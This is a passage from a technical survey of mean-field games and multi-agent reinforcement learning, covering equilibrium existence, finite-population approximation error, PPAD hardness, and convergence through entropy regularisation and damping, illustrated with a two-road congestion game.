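More recent work restores the contraction by having the agents look for a different equilibrium. Zhang and Mazumdar's *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) studies two risk-averse players whose responses are smoothed, so that a small change in payoffs no longer flips a player from one action to another. It proves that the corresponding update is a contraction under certain conditions. The update's unique fixed point gives a "risk-averse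 quantal-response equilibrium" of the whole game, which the players can compute state by state. *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026) simplifies the update by removing aversion to risks that come from the environment, and again proves a contraction for two players. The result does not require a global optimum or a saddle point, but the players generally do not reach a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

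*Kant-Q* (2026) goes further and removes strategic choice from the update. In its algorithm for symmetric games, each agent values an action by what would happen if everyone took it. This turns the game into an ordinary Markov decision process, so the update is a contraction and all agents converge to the same Q-table. If each state has a single best common action, every agent's greedy choice is that action from some finite time onward.

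The two-road game meets this uniqueness requirement, since everyone pays 1 if all take A and 5/4 if all take B. The agents would therefore learn to take A. But a lone driver who moved to B would pay only 3/8, so the exploitability is 5/8. The convergence guarantee is strong here, but the result is far from a Nash equilibrium. The algorithm also learns about the common actions only from steps on which all the agents happen to choose the same action. If eight drivers choose at random, this happens on one step in 128 on average, and the proportion halves with each additional driver.

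### Later versions of MF-Q

Most extensions of MF-Q relax assumptions about the agents or their information, so they don't solve the problem of multiple equilibria. The 2020 multi-type version would not change the eight drivers' stage game, because the drivers are identical and would all belong to one type. A 2021 version for partially observable environments no longer assumes that agents have global information. According to *Decentralized Mean Field Games* (Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), that version still aims for a Nash equilibrium and adds assumptions about the agents' statistical beliefs that are hard to verify in practice.

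Their decentralised version makes a larger change. Agents may have different rewards and policies, and each learns from its own estimate of the mean field. An agent is in equilibrium when its policy is optimal given its estimate and generates that same estimate. This definition does not include the other agents' policies, so there is no joint equilibrium to select at each step.

The consistency requirement is unusual, however, because the estimate evolves as though the whole population used the agent's own policy, which may not be true when agents differ. To connect the estimate to the real population, Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues assume that after some finite time every agent's estimate is exact within its neighbourhood. They then state that a Q-learning update converges to the decentralised equilibrium. Their model has infinitely many agents, and the proofs adapt techniques from mean-field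 games.

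## What continuity of the infinite-population model guarantees, and what it does not

An agent facing a fixed mean field has an ordinary Markov decision process to solve, and its optimal value changes only slightly when the rewards and transition probabilities change slightly. The jumps in value that complicate the finite-agent proof therefore do not arise. The remaining task is to find a mean field that reproduces itself when every agent responds to it optimally.

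If rewards and transitions depend continuously on the mean field, a mean-field equilibrium always exists, and its policy is nearly an equilibrium in a large enough finite population. But the population may have to be exponentially large, and no known method finds a mean-field equilibrium efficiently in every continuous game.

### What continuity requires

Write R(s, a, μ) for the reward and P(s, a, μ) for the distribution of the next state. Lipschitz continuity, which is slightly stronger than continuity, limits how fast both can change with μ:

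|R(s, a, μ) − R(s, a, μ′)| ≤ L_R ‖μ − μ′‖,

‖P(s, a, μ) − P(s, a, μ′)‖ ≤ L_P ‖μ − μ′‖.

Here ‖μ − μ′‖ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, and the constants L_R and L_P can be any size. The two-road game meets the condition because each road's cost changes by exactly as much as its share of the drivers.

Thresholds make the model discontinuous, and a discontinuous model may have no equilibrium. Suppose road A is free when at most half the drivers use it and costs 1 otherwise, while road B always costs 1/2. Everyone then prefers A when at most half take it and B when more than half do, so no split is an equilibrium. If the cost of A instead rises steeply but continuously from 0 to 1 as its share passes one half, then at some share A costs exactly 1/2. Drivers are indifferent between the roads at that share, so that split is an equilibrium.

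### Why an equilibrium exists

Saldi, Başar and Raginsky (2016), in *Markov-Nash Equilibria in Mean-Field Games with Discounted Cost*, proved that an equilibrium exists in infinite-horizon discounted games. Because they allow infinitely many states, they need extra conditions on how fast costs and states can grow. With finitely many states and actions, continuity is enough.

Their proof looks for a sequence ν of joint distributions of states and actions, one for each time step. Both the mean field and the policy can be read off from ν. For any candidate ν, let Γ(ν) be the set of all sequences ν′ that meet two conditions:

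- At each step, the states in ν′ have the distribution that ν produces from the step before.
- ν′ puts all its probability on actions that are optimal against the mean field of ν.

If ν is in Γ(ν), it is consistent and optimal, so it is a mean-field equilibrium. Γ(ν) is a set rather than a single sequence because an agent may have several optimal actions.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem (1941) guarantees that some ν belongs to Γ(ν) under three conditions. The set of candidates must be compact and convex. Each Γ(ν) must be convex and contain at least one sequence. Γ must also have a closed graph, which means that if νₙ converges to ν, ν′ₙ converges to ν′, and ν′ₙ belongs to Γ(νₙ) for every n, then ν′ belongs to Γ(ν).

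Convexity holds because any mixture of optimal actions is also optimal. Continuity makes the graph closed. As the mean fields converge, so do the optimal values, and an action that is optimal for every mean field in the sequence is also optimal for the limit.

In the two-road game, the fixed point is a share of x = 5/8 on road A, where every mixture of the two roads is a best response. If all drivers had to make the same choice without randomising, the only best responses at x = 5/8 would be 0 and 1, and there would be no fixed point.

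Kakutani's theorem does not show how to find the fixed point. If we start from x = 0 and repeatedly take the best response, x alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Existence proofs based on contraction do show how to find it, but they need much more than continuity.

Continuity is also not quite enough when agents minimize their undiscounted long-run average cost. For that case, Saldi (2019), in *Discrete-time average-cost mean-field games on Polish spaces*, again used Kakutani's theorem but added "drift and minorization" conditions. Roughly, these keep an agent's state from drifting away indefinitely and make the effect of its starting state fade over time.

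### How a finite crowd approaches the mean field

With N agents, the empirical distribution, which is the actual share of agents in each state, replaces the mean field. It differs from the mean field for two reasons.

In a finite population, a single agent still has some influence. A deviating agent replaces one point out of N, as *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) puts it in a proof about policies learned from recorded data, so its effect is of order 1/N. Chance also affects the share of agents in each state. If each agent is in a given state with probability 1/2, independently of the rest, the actual share typically differs from 1/2 by about 1/(2√N). With 10,000 agents, one agent changes a share by 0.0001, whereas chance typically changes it by 0.005.

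Chance errors can also build up over time. The agents start out independent, but their states become dependent because they all react to the same empirical distribution. As N grows, that distribution becomes almost deterministic, and any small group of agents behaves almost independently again. Mathematicians call this propagation of chaos, where "chaos" means independence.

Yardim, Goldman and He worked out the size of the error in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, for finitely many states and actions. Let eₕ be the expected distance between the empirical distribution and the mean field after h steps, when all agents use the same policy. Let L be the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two population distributions under the same policy. Then

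e₀ ≤ c/√N and eₕ₊₁ ≤ L eₕ + c/√N,

where c is about 1.25 times the number of states. The term c/√N is the fresh randomness of each step, and L eₕ is the old error carried forward. Adding these up gives

eₕ ≤ (1 + L + L² + … + Lʰ) c/√N.

The sum in brackets never exceeds 2 if L is 1/2, equals h + 1 if L is 1, and reaches 2,047 after ten steps if L is 2. When transitions do not depend on the mean field, L is at most 1, because applying the same transition probabilities to two distributions cannot increase the distance between them.

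### From the limit back to N agents

Suppose every agent uses the mean-field equilibrium policy π, and one agent considers switching to π′. Write J_N(π′, π) for the expected reward of an agent that uses π′ while the other N − 1 use π, and μ for the equilibrium mean field. The gain from switching is

[J_N(π′, π) − J(π′, μ)] + [J(π′, μ) − J(π, μ)] + [J(π, μ) − J_N(π, π)].

The middle bracket cannot be positive, since π is optimal against μ. Each outer bracket compares the same policy in the finite game and in the limit, and shrinks as the empirical distribution approaches μ. Algorithms rarely find an exact equilibrium. If π is only an approximate equilibrium, with exploitability δ in the limit, the middle bracket adds at most δ.

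Saldi and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem: for every ε > 0 there is an N(ε) such that, in any game with at least N(ε) agents, no agent can gain more than ε by deviating from π. Transitions may depend on the mean field, whereas in most earlier discrete-time work it affected only the costs. The agents' initial states must be drawn independently from the same distribution. With infinitely many states, continuity must also hold uniformly, and π must vary continuously with the state.

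The theorem covers only deviations to Markov policies, in which an agent's action depends on the time and its own state. It does not cover deviations in which an agent also responds to what it observes of the rest of the population. This makes no difference in the limit, where the mean field is known in advance, but in a finite population an agent can learn something from observing the others. The theorem also gives no formula for N(ε).

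### The two-road game with N drivers

The mean-field policy is to take A with probability 5/8. If the other N − 1 drivers do this, the expected costs for the remaining driver are:

- Road A: [1 + (N − 1) · 5/8]/N = 5/8 + 3/(8N)
- Road B: [1 + (N − 1) · 3/8]/N + 1/4 = 5/8 + 5/(8N)

A driver who also follows the policy has an average cost of 5/8 + 15/(32N). Always taking A instead lowers this by 15/(32N) − 12/(32N) = 3/(32N). With eight drivers, the reduction is 3/256, or about 0.012, from an average cost of about 0.68. So the mean-field policy is a good approximation even for eight drivers. Their exact symmetric equilibrium, found earlier, is to take A with probability 9/14, which is close to 5/8.

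This calculation assumes that the driver cannot see the others' choices. A driver who knew which roads the other seven had chosen could always pick the better one, and would save about 0.13 on average, roughly 11 times as much. In this game, this saving also shrinks to zero as N grows, but only at the rate 1/√N.

The gain of 3/(32N) shrinks faster than the general bounds do because the costs are linear in the shares, so days with too many drivers on A cancel out days with too few. They no longer cancel out if the costs have a kink. Suppose the traffic lights on road A work best when its share x is exactly 5/8, and any other share adds a delay of |x − 5/8|. The only mean-field equilibrium is still 5/8, where the added delay is zero. But in a finite population the share is almost never exactly 5/8, and the expected added delay on A is about 0.39/√N. A driver can then save about 0.24/√N by always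 taking B. The costs are still Lipschitz, so a general bound for Lipschitz games cannot shrink faster than 1/√N.

### Known rates

Yardim and colleagues give explicit bounds for two kinds of Lipschitz game. In a game with a finite horizon of H steps, the policy and mean field may change from step to step. If each of N agents uses the equilibrium policy, the most that one can gain by deviating is of order

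H²(1 − Lᴴ) / ((1 − L)√N) if L ≠ 1, and H³/√N if L = 1.

In a stationary game, the horizon is infinite, rewards are discounted by γ, and a single policy keeps a single distribution unchanged. This case requires the extra assumption that L is at most 1 for every policy. The gain is then of order 1/((1 − γ)³√N).

Before this, most results for games with states, such as the theorem of Saldi and colleagues, showed only that the error tends to zero. *Linear Mean-Field Games with Discounted Cost* (2023) does give an explicit relation between the error and N, for stationary equilibria in a linear model. For continuous time, Carmona and Delarue obtained a rate of N^(−1/(d + 4)) in 2013, where d is the dimension of the state space. When d is 6, halving that bound takes about 1,000 times as many agents, compared with four times as many at a rate of 1/√N.

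The finite-horizon bound is worrying because it grows exponentially with the horizon. If L is 2, each extra step roughly doubles the error, so keeping the error constant takes about four times as many agents per extra step. Because an upper bound can be too pessimistic, Yardim and colleagues constructed a game in which the error does grow exponentially.

### A crowd that cannot stay balanced

The game has two places, Left and Right, and each agent starts in either with probability 1/2. Each round has two steps. In the first, each agent chooses action A or B and moves to one of four further states, which record where it was and what it chose. In the second, agents collect their rewards and then move to Left or Right for the next round.

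Their choices have no effect on where they go next. If x is the share of agents who were on the left, each agent goes left with probability

1/2 + 8(x − 1/2),

cut off at 0 and 1. With a continuum of agents, x is exactly 1/2, and it stays there forever. With finitely many, any imbalance grows about eightfold in every round. Yardim and colleagues prove growth by at least a factor of five per round with high probability, once there is a noticeable imbalance.

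Suppose there are 10,000 agents and the share on the left starts at 0.505, a typical deviation from 0.5. Without further randomness, the share goes to 0.54, then 0.82, then 1, and from then on all the agents move together. With a million agents, 100 times as many, a typical start is 0.5005, and the share reaches 1 after four rounds instead of three.

This collapse roughly halves the reward of agents who keep mixing A and B. Apart from two small terms, the reward for action A is the share of agents on the agent's own side divided by the share on the fuller side. The reward for B is the share on the opposite side divided by the share on the fuller side. In the mean-field limit both sides are equally full, so both rewards are 1, and a small bonus for the less common action makes an even mix of A and B the only equilibrium. Once a finite population has gathered on one side, however, the reward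 is about 1 for A and about 0 for B. Agents who keep mixing then earn 1/2 per round on average, while one who always chooses A earns nearly twice as much.

The deviating agent can always choose A without observing the population. This is a Markov policy, so the restriction on deviations in the theorem of Saldi and colleagues does not explain the failure. The example is also consistent with that theorem, which concerns a fixed game as N grows. Here the horizon H grows too, and the required N grows with it. For any H, either N is at least of order 2ᴴ or the gain from deviating is at least proportional to H, which is a fixed fraction of the total available reward.

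The constants in the proof are loose. For a million agents, the proved lower bound on the gain is roughly H/4 − 29, which is positive only for horizons of more than about 115 steps. The crowd typically gathers within about eight steps, so a million agents are too few at much shorter horizons than the proof can show.

The example is artificial in that the population is balanced at a point where a small deviation can tip it. But L_P is only 8 and L_R only 2, so no individual agent's rewards or transitions are extremely sensitive to the population. The finite game is also easy to play well. Yardim and colleagues note that for long horizons some policy that never changes over time has a small exploitability per step. Always choosing A is such a policy in this game, but the mean-field limit leads to the wrong policy.

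If transitions do not depend on the mean field, the example cannot arise. L is then at most 1, and the finite-horizon bound of H³/√N applies. Many convergence results for finite-horizon games already make this assumption.

### The stationary version

For stationary games, Yardim and colleagues use nearly the same construction, changed so that an even split is the only distribution that stays put. For every N and every discount factor γ between 1/√2 and 1, they obtain a game with six states and two actions in which an agent can gain at least on the order of

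N to the power −log₂(1/γ).

At γ = 1/√2 the exponent is −1/2, which gives the usual 1/√N rate. The bound shrinks far more slowly when γ is closer to 1. At γ = 0.95 the exponent is about −0.074, so halving this bound takes roughly 12,000 times as many agents. At γ = 0.99 it takes about 6 × 10²⁰ times as many.

Strictly, this is a family of games, because the bonus for the less common action has to shrink as N grows. The result therefore shows that no better rate can hold for all Lipschitz games with these constants, but it does not give the rate for any one fixed game. The positive result still holds when L is at most 1, so that assumption cannot simply be dropped.

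More recent bounds of order 1/√N avoid such dynamics by assumption or keep the horizon fixed:

- *Mean-Field Diffuser* has an error that grows only like H², but it assumes a bound on the exponential factor that would otherwise multiply it.
- *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony* (2026) lets only some of the agents act at each step. Its bound requires that the influence of the population does not dominate the agents' transitions. The weaker that influence, the fewer agents need to act at once.
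- *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation* (2025) considers a designer who sets the rules of a finite-horizon game. Both the agents' gain from deviating and the error in the designer's own objective are of order 1/√N.

*Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games* (2025) relaxes a different assumption, that all agents are interchangeable, by allowing several types of player. It bounds the difference between average exploitability in the finite game and in the limit, with an error term for each type. Cui, Fabian and colleagues (2024) showed in *Major-Minor Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the rate is also 1/√N in cooperative systems with finitely many states, under Lipschitz conditions.

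### Why finding the equilibrium can be hard

Even if the population is large enough, the equilibrium can be hard to compute. Yardim and colleagues proved that for Lipschitz games this can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game with finitely many players. Their results assume that the algorithm is given the exact rewards and transition probabilities, so the difficulty does not come from learning from samples.

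The relevant class of problems, PPAD, is easiest to understand through a puzzle called End-of-the-Line. The puzzle is set in a finite network of one-way streets, where every junction has at most one street in and at most one street out. We are given a junction with a street out but none in, and have to find another starting point or a dead end. One must exist, because a path that starts somewhere and never branches or merges has to stop somewhere. We could find it by following the streets from the given junction, but this can take exponentially many steps, because the network is described by a short program and may have exponentially many junctions.

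PPAD consists of all search problems that can be translated efficiently into End-of-the-Line. A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in PPAD and End-of-the-Line can also be translated efficiently into it. An efficient algorithm for one complete problem would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in PPAD, including finding a Nash equilibrium in any two-player game. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists. Finding a mean-field equilibrium fits naturally into this class, since a fixed-point theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists without showing how to find it.

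Yardim and colleagues proved that three problems are PPAD-complete:

| Problem | Transitions | Rewards | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a stationary distribution for a given policy | Depend on the mean field | Play no part | A fixed constant divided by the number of states |
| Find an equilibrium of a two-step game | Independent of the mean field | Lipschitz, built from arithmetic, maxima and minima | A fixed constant divided by the number of states |
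| Find an equilibrium of a two-step game | Independent of the mean field | Linear in the mean field | Chosen by the user |

In the stationary problem, even finding the population distribution that a fixed policy produces is hard. With a finite horizon, we can compute it by starting from the initial distribution and working forward one step at a time. A stationary distribution has to reproduce itself, so finding one is a fixed-point problem. The hardness proof encodes a network of simple gates as a problem of this kind. The gates add, compare or output constants, and their connections may form loops. Each gate gets its own state, and the share of the population in that state represents the gate's output. A stationary distribution then corresponds to a consistent set of outputs for the whole network. Some published algorithms assume that the stationary distribution is available without any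 computation.

In the two-step game with Lipschitz rewards, the difficulty comes from the incentives, not the transitions. Each gate's output is now the probability of choosing one of two actions from a particular starting state. The rewards favor raising that probability when it is below the gate's correct value and lowering it when it is above.

The linear case has the simplest construction, and it shows that interchangeable agents do not make a game easy to solve. Take any two-player game. Half the population starts in a state for player 1 and half in a state for player 2. In the first step, each agent picks one of its player's strategies and moves to a state that represents it. In the second, its reward is based on that strategy's average payoff against the other half of the population. All agents follow the same rules, but their starting states give them different roles. A mean-field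 equilibrium of this game is a Nash equilibrium of the original one. If both players have the same number of strategies and the mean-field solution has exploitability ε, neither player can gain more than 8ε by changing strategy in the original game.

In the linear case, the required accuracy ε is part of the input, so the result does not rule out an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in 1/ε, which might be good enough in practice. The other two problems are hard even when ε is constant.

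These are worst-case results. The computing time may grow very quickly with the number of states, not the number of agents, and many particular games are easy. The two-road game, for example, takes one line of algebra. Unless PPAD problems can be solved efficiently, the results rule out an efficient algorithm that relies on Lipschitz continuity alone. Making the transitions independent of the crowd removes the exponential error in the finite-horizon approximation, but it is not enough to guarantee an efficient algorithm either. The known efficient methods for such games also need an assumption about the rewards, usually that agents dislike crowds.

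## Guarantees from contraction and smoothed responses

The most direct algorithm for solving a mean-field game starts with a guess of the mean field. It computes a best response to that mean field, then computes the mean field that results when every agent uses that response, and repeats. If the mean field stops changing, the current policy is a best response to the mean field it produces, so it is an equilibrium.

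This fixed-point iteration converges if its map is a contraction, which also guarantees that the equilibrium exists and is unique. Continuity alone is not enough for convergence. In the two-road game, the iteration alternates between 0 and 1 forever. With finitely many actions, however, plain best responses almost never give a contraction. The usual remedy is to smooth the best responses, which changes the equilibrium that the algorithm finds.

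### Banach's theorem and the smallness conditions

Let F be the map from one mean field to the next, and suppose that for some constant c below 1

distance(F(μ), F(μ′)) ≤ c · distance(μ, μ′) for all μ and μ′.

Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that F has exactly one fixed point and that the iteration converges to it from any starting guess. After k rounds the error is at most cᵏ times the initial error. The iterates converge because each step is at most c times as long as the one before, so the total length of the steps is finite. There cannot be two fixed points, because F would have to bring them closer together while leaving both where they are.

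Guo, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Mean-Field Games*, state the requirement in terms of three sensitivities:

- d₁ is how far the optimal policy moves per unit of change in the mean field.
- d₂ is how far the next mean field moves per unit of change in the policy.
- d₃ is how far the next mean field moves per unit of change in the current one, if the policy stays the same.

A small change in the mean field therefore affects the next round through the policy, with factor d₁d₂, and directly, with factor d₃. If d₁d₂ + d₃ < 1, the map is a contraction.

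Guo and Laurière give a version for a finite horizon H. They assume that every mean field has a unique best response, which moves at most L_BR times as far as the mean field. They then require L_BR · L_EMF < 1, where

L_EMF = 1 + (L_P + |S||A|) + … + (L_P + |S||A|)ᴴ.

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and L_P measures how strongly transitions depend on the crowd. With two states, two actions and a horizon of 10, L_EMF is about 1.4 million even when L_P = 0, so the best response would have to be almost completely insensitive to the crowd.

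### Why plain best responses do not contract

In a finite game, an agent facing a fixed mean field always has a deterministic optimal policy, and there are only finitely many deterministic policies. Cui and Koeppl used these facts in *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning* to prove that if the algorithm picks its best responses from a finite set of policies, F is either constant or not Lipschitz.

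If F takes only finitely many values, there is a smallest distance D > 0 between two different values. If F(μ) and F(μ′) differ, we can divide the straight line from μ to μ′ into n equal steps, and F must change by at least D over at least one of them. We can make the steps as short as we like by increasing n, so F has no Lipschitz constant, let alone one below 1.

Breaking ties by giving equal probability to all optimal actions doesn't help, since that rule also produces only finitely many policies. In the two-road game, the best response jumps from A to B at the equilibrium share of 5/8.

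The same argument applies to the best-response map on its own, and it restricts where the smallness conditions can hold. In a finite game, a unique best response is deterministic, so Guo and Laurière's theorem can apply only if the same policy is best against every mean field. Their example is a game in which one action always gives a higher reward. The condition of Guo and colleagues has the same limitation when the algorithm breaks ties by a fixed rule. In such games, an agent's best policy doesn't depend on what the other agents do, so there is little interaction for a theory to explain.

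The conditions are more useful when actions are continuous, because a best response can then shift gradually. A driver can slow down slightly as traffic thickens, but changing roads means switching entirely from one to another. *Learning in Discounted-cost and Average-cost Mean-field Games* (2019) proves a contraction for games in which each agent has a single best action that varies smoothly with the mean field. The usual way to ensure this is to assume that costs are strongly convex in the action, meaning that they curve upwards at some minimum rate.

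An iteration that is not a contraction can still converge. If drivers preferred the busier road, for example, it could settle after one round. But Guo and colleagues found that with greedy best responses, the population distribution kept fluctuating in a repeated auction for advertising slots, even with 10,000 Q-learning updates per round. The auction had 10 budget levels and 10 possible bids.

### Smoothing the response

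Entropy regularisation removes the jump by paying agents to randomise. An agent with action values q(a) now maximises

Σₐ π(a) q(a) − T Σₐ π(a) log π(a),

where the temperature T sets the size of the bonus. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another must leave the total unchanged. This means that q(a) − T log π(a) is the same for every action, so π(a) is proportional to exp(q(a)/T). The best response is now the softmax that MF-Q uses. It is unique, and it changes gradually: if no action value changes by more than some amount, the probabilities change by at most that amount divided by T, added up over all actions.

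Cui and Koeppl studied two versions. One applies the softmax to the ordinary optimal Q-values. The other puts the bonus into the objective, so that the Q-values include bonuses from future steps as well. Both have fixed points at every positive temperature if rewards and transitions are continuous. If they are also Lipschitz, both maps become contractions at high enough temperatures. For the softmax of ordinary Q-values, it is enough that

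T > ½ |A|(|A| − 1) K_Q K_Ψ,

where K_Q measures how fast the Q-values change with the mean field and K_Ψ how fast the mean field changes with the policy. The factor in front is 1 for two actions and 45 for ten.

Guo and colleagues also switched to a softmax, and their algorithm then settled after about 10 rounds in the auction. But their convergence theorem still assumes d₁d₂ + d₃ < 1 for the original best responses. It uses the softmax only to approximate them, with a temperature that falls towards zero as the required accuracy increases. The theorem therefore has the same difficulty that Cui and Koeppl identified, and the experiments support the algorithm better than the proof does. Later work often imposes the condition on the softmax response itself, as *Oracle-free Reinforcement Learning in Mean-Field Games along a Single Sample Path* (2022) does for an agent that learns from its own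 experience.

The auction experiments also compare the algorithm directly with MF-Q. For 20 bidders, Guo and colleagues measured how much a bidder could gain by deviating, relative to the best value it could obtain. The average was 0.065 for their algorithm, 0.101 for MF-Q and 0.220 for independent Q-learning. With more bidders, this relative gain fell for their algorithm and rose for the other two. These results come from one game with interchangeable bidders, the setting that best suits the infinite-population limit.

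### The price of smoothing in the two-road game

If drivers respond to a share x on road A with a softmax, the new share is

B(x) = 1 / (1 + exp((2x − 5/4)/T)).

The slope of B is −(2/T) · B(x)(1 − B(x)). Since B(x)(1 − B(x)) is at most 1/4, the slope is at most 1/(2T) in absolute value, and the map is a contraction whenever T is above 1/2. The general formula of Cui and Koeppl would require T above 1.

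At T = 1 the iteration converges from any start, but to a share of about 0.54 instead of the true equilibrium of 5/8. Lower temperatures bring the fixed point closer to the equilibrium. At T = 0.1 it is about 0.60, but plain iteration no longer converges to it. Starting from an even split, the share on A goes to 0.92, then to 0.003, and then alternates between nearly 1 and nearly 0. The next table shows how the fixed point and its exploitability in the original game vary with the temperature. The last column concerns damping, a remedy discussed later, in which the share moves only part of the way towards B(x) in each round.

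| Temperature | Share on A at the fixed point | Exploitability | Steps for which the update contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.542 | 0.076 | Any, including the full step |
| 0.5 | 0.562 | 0.055 | Below 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.604 | 0.017 | Below 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.6225 | 0.002 | Below 0.039 |

An even split has an exploitability of 0.125. At T = 0.5, the edge of the guaranteed range, the fixed point is only halfway from that split to the equilibrium. The range could not extend much lower for plain iteration here, because the fixed point becomes unstable below about T = 0.49.

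When the objective includes the bonus, the bias can be bounded in general. Against its own mean field, the regularised policy earns at least as much reward plus bonus as any alternative. The bonus is between 0 and T log |A| per step, so over H steps no deviation can gain more than H · T · log |A| in actual reward. Cui and Koeppl proved a matching result for finite populations, showing that regularised equilibria become approximate Nash equilibria as the temperature falls to zero and the number of agents grows. Because this result needs a low temperature and the contraction theorem needs a high one, whether any temperature satisfies both depends on the game.

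Cui and Koeppl found no temperature at which their algorithm both converged and performed well in a taxi-dispatch problem, where most states require one specific action. High temperatures push the agents towards the uniformly random policy, which had an exploitability of about 35 in that problem.

Cui and Koeppl proposed "prior descent" to reduce the bias. The bonus rewards closeness to a reference policy instead of randomness, and the policy from each run becomes the reference for the next. In the two-road game with T = 1, successive runs end at 0.542, 0.569, 0.587 and 0.600, rising towards 5/8, while every run stays within the range where contraction guarantees convergence. In an epidemic model, prior descent reduced exploitability to about 0.07, from about 0.28 for the best result with a fixed uniform reference. Cui and Koeppl give no general proof that prior descent converges, and with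 a constant temperature the epidemic runs had not settled after 1,000 rounds.

The bias matters only if the aim is to find a Nash equilibrium. *Bounded Rationality Equilibrium Learning in Mean Field Games* (2024) treats softmax fixed points as equilibria of agents who make mistakes. If real drivers choose roads that way, 0.54 may be a better prediction than 5/8. But the temperature is then a property of the drivers, so a modeler can't raise it just to make the algorithm converge.

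### Regularisation against interaction

Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2020), in *Q-Learning in Regularized Mean-field Games*, objected to the practice of simply assuming a contraction. Proving one takes real work, they argued, so "it is not judicious to state this as an assumption". They derived it from Lipschitz bounds on the rewards and transitions of discounted games with a stationary mean field. Their regulariser can be any function that is strongly convex with some constant ρ, which for entropy is the temperature. The contraction factor is

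(3K₁/2)(1 + K/ρ),

where K measures how fast the Q-values change with the mean field. The constant K₁ limits how much the next-state distribution can change with the crowd, and also with the agent's own state and action.

Stronger regularisation shrinks K/ρ, but K₁ must still be below 2/3 however strong the regularisation is. This excludes many ordinary models. Suppose there are two states and an agent stays where it is with probability 0.9. The next-state distributions are then (0.9, 0.1) from one state and (0.1, 0.9) from the other. Their absolute differences add up to 1.6, so K₁ is at least 1.6 even if the crowd has no effect on anyone's movements. Smoothing does not lower K₁, because it makes the policy less sensitive but does not change the transitions.

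A recent result extends this approach to agents who care about their long-run average reward. Without discounting, the contraction has to come from the transitions. Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion*, assume that all next-state distributions share a common part of total probability ω, whatever the state, the action and the crowd. With probability ω, in other words, the next state doesn't depend on any of these. They prove that the map from one population distribution to the next has a contraction factor of at most

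K₁ + K₁C/(2T) + (1 − ω), where C = (2L₁/ω)(1 + K₁/ω),

and L₁ is the Lipschitz constant of the rewards. K₁ accounts for the crowd's direct effect on transitions, and K₁C/(2T) for its effect through the policy. The remaining 1 − ω is the part of any difference between two populations that persists into the next step. The factor is below 1 if K₁ < ω and

T > K₁L₁(ω + K₁) / (ω²(ω − K₁)).

An equilibrium of the regularised game then exists, its population distribution is unique, and the iteration converges to it geometrically. Akbaş and colleagues do not study how well the equilibrium works for a finite population. The theorem does not cover the two-road game. To fit the model, the road would have to be the driver's state, but the driver could then choose the next state outright, so there would be no common part and ω would be zero.

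Their numerical example is a communication network in which users have a good or a bad connection and choose between a stable route and a cheap one. K₁ is 0.20 and ω is 0.68, so the temperature must exceed 0.793. They set it to 2, which gives a contraction factor of 0.71, and the iteration reached the equilibrium in 20 rounds.

At that temperature users choose almost at random, taking the cheap route about 53% of the time with a good connection and 52% with a bad one. Without the bonus for randomness they should always take it, because the stable route costs 0.30 more and the better connection it brings is worth at most about 0.16. The bonus makes up more than four-fifths of the regularised objective, 1.38 out of 1.71. The actual reward is about 0.32 per step, and a user who switched to always taking the cheap route would gain almost 0.10.

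The example also converges without regularisation. Congestion affects both routes equally, so the same route is best at every level of congestion. The best response is therefore constant, the only case in which plain iteration can contract under Cui and Koeppl's theorem. The example confirms the calculations, but a game in which congestion changes the users' best response would be a harder test.

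### Smaller steps

Damping keeps the temperature low and slows the population down instead. In the two-road game, the damped update is

x ← (1 − α)x + αB(x),

as though only a fraction α of the drivers reconsidered their choice each day. The fixed points stay the same. At T = 0.1 the slope of B lies between −5 and 0, so the slope of the damped update lies between 1 − 6α and 1 − α. This is a contraction for any α below 1/3. With α = 1/4 and everyone starting on road A, the share goes from 1 to 0.750, 0.582, 0.612, 0.600 and 0.606, closing in on 0.604.

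Guo and Laurière prove a general version. Let Φ be the map from one mean field to the next under a fixed response rule, such as a softmax, and let G(μ) = μ − Φ(μ) be the residual, which is zero exactly at a fixed point. Writing ‖·‖ for ordinary Euclidean length, suppose that there are constants m > 0 and M such that, for all μ and μ′,

(G(μ) − G(μ′)) · (μ − μ′) ≥ m‖μ − μ′‖²,

‖G(μ) − G(μ′)‖ ≤ M‖μ − μ′‖.

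The upper inequality makes the residual strongly monotone. The damped update replaces μ with μ − αG(μ). Apply it to two mean fields and expand the squared distance between the results:

‖(μ − μ′) − α(G(μ) − G(μ′))‖²
= ‖μ − μ′‖² − 2α(G(μ) − G(μ′)) · (μ − μ′) + α²‖G(μ) − G(μ′)‖²
≤ (1 − 2αm + α²M²)‖μ − μ′‖².

The factor in brackets is below 1 whenever 0 < α < 2m/M². If α is also at most 1, the update is a contraction, and the result follows from Banach's theorem.

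This condition is weaker than requiring Φ to contract. If Φ contracts in Euclidean distance with factor c, the residual is strongly monotone with m = 1 − c. The converse fails in the two-road game at T = 0.1, where m is 1 even though Φ has slopes as steep as −5. The general bound on the step is conservative. M is 6 in this game, so the theorem allows only α < 1/18, about a sixth of what the direct calculation allows.

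For drivers who avoid traffic, damping therefore guarantees convergence even with little smoothing, but the guarantee then requires smaller steps, which slow convergence. At T = 0.01, the fixed point is within 0.003 of the equilibrium, but the guaranteed steps are below 0.04. Some smoothing is still necessary for convergence to a point. With plain best responses and a constant step, the share would keep jumping across 5/8, because all the drivers who reconsider on a given day choose the same road. If agents are instead drawn to crowds, the slope of the response at a fixed point can exceed 1, and then no positive step makes the update a contraction there.

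### Checking the conditions

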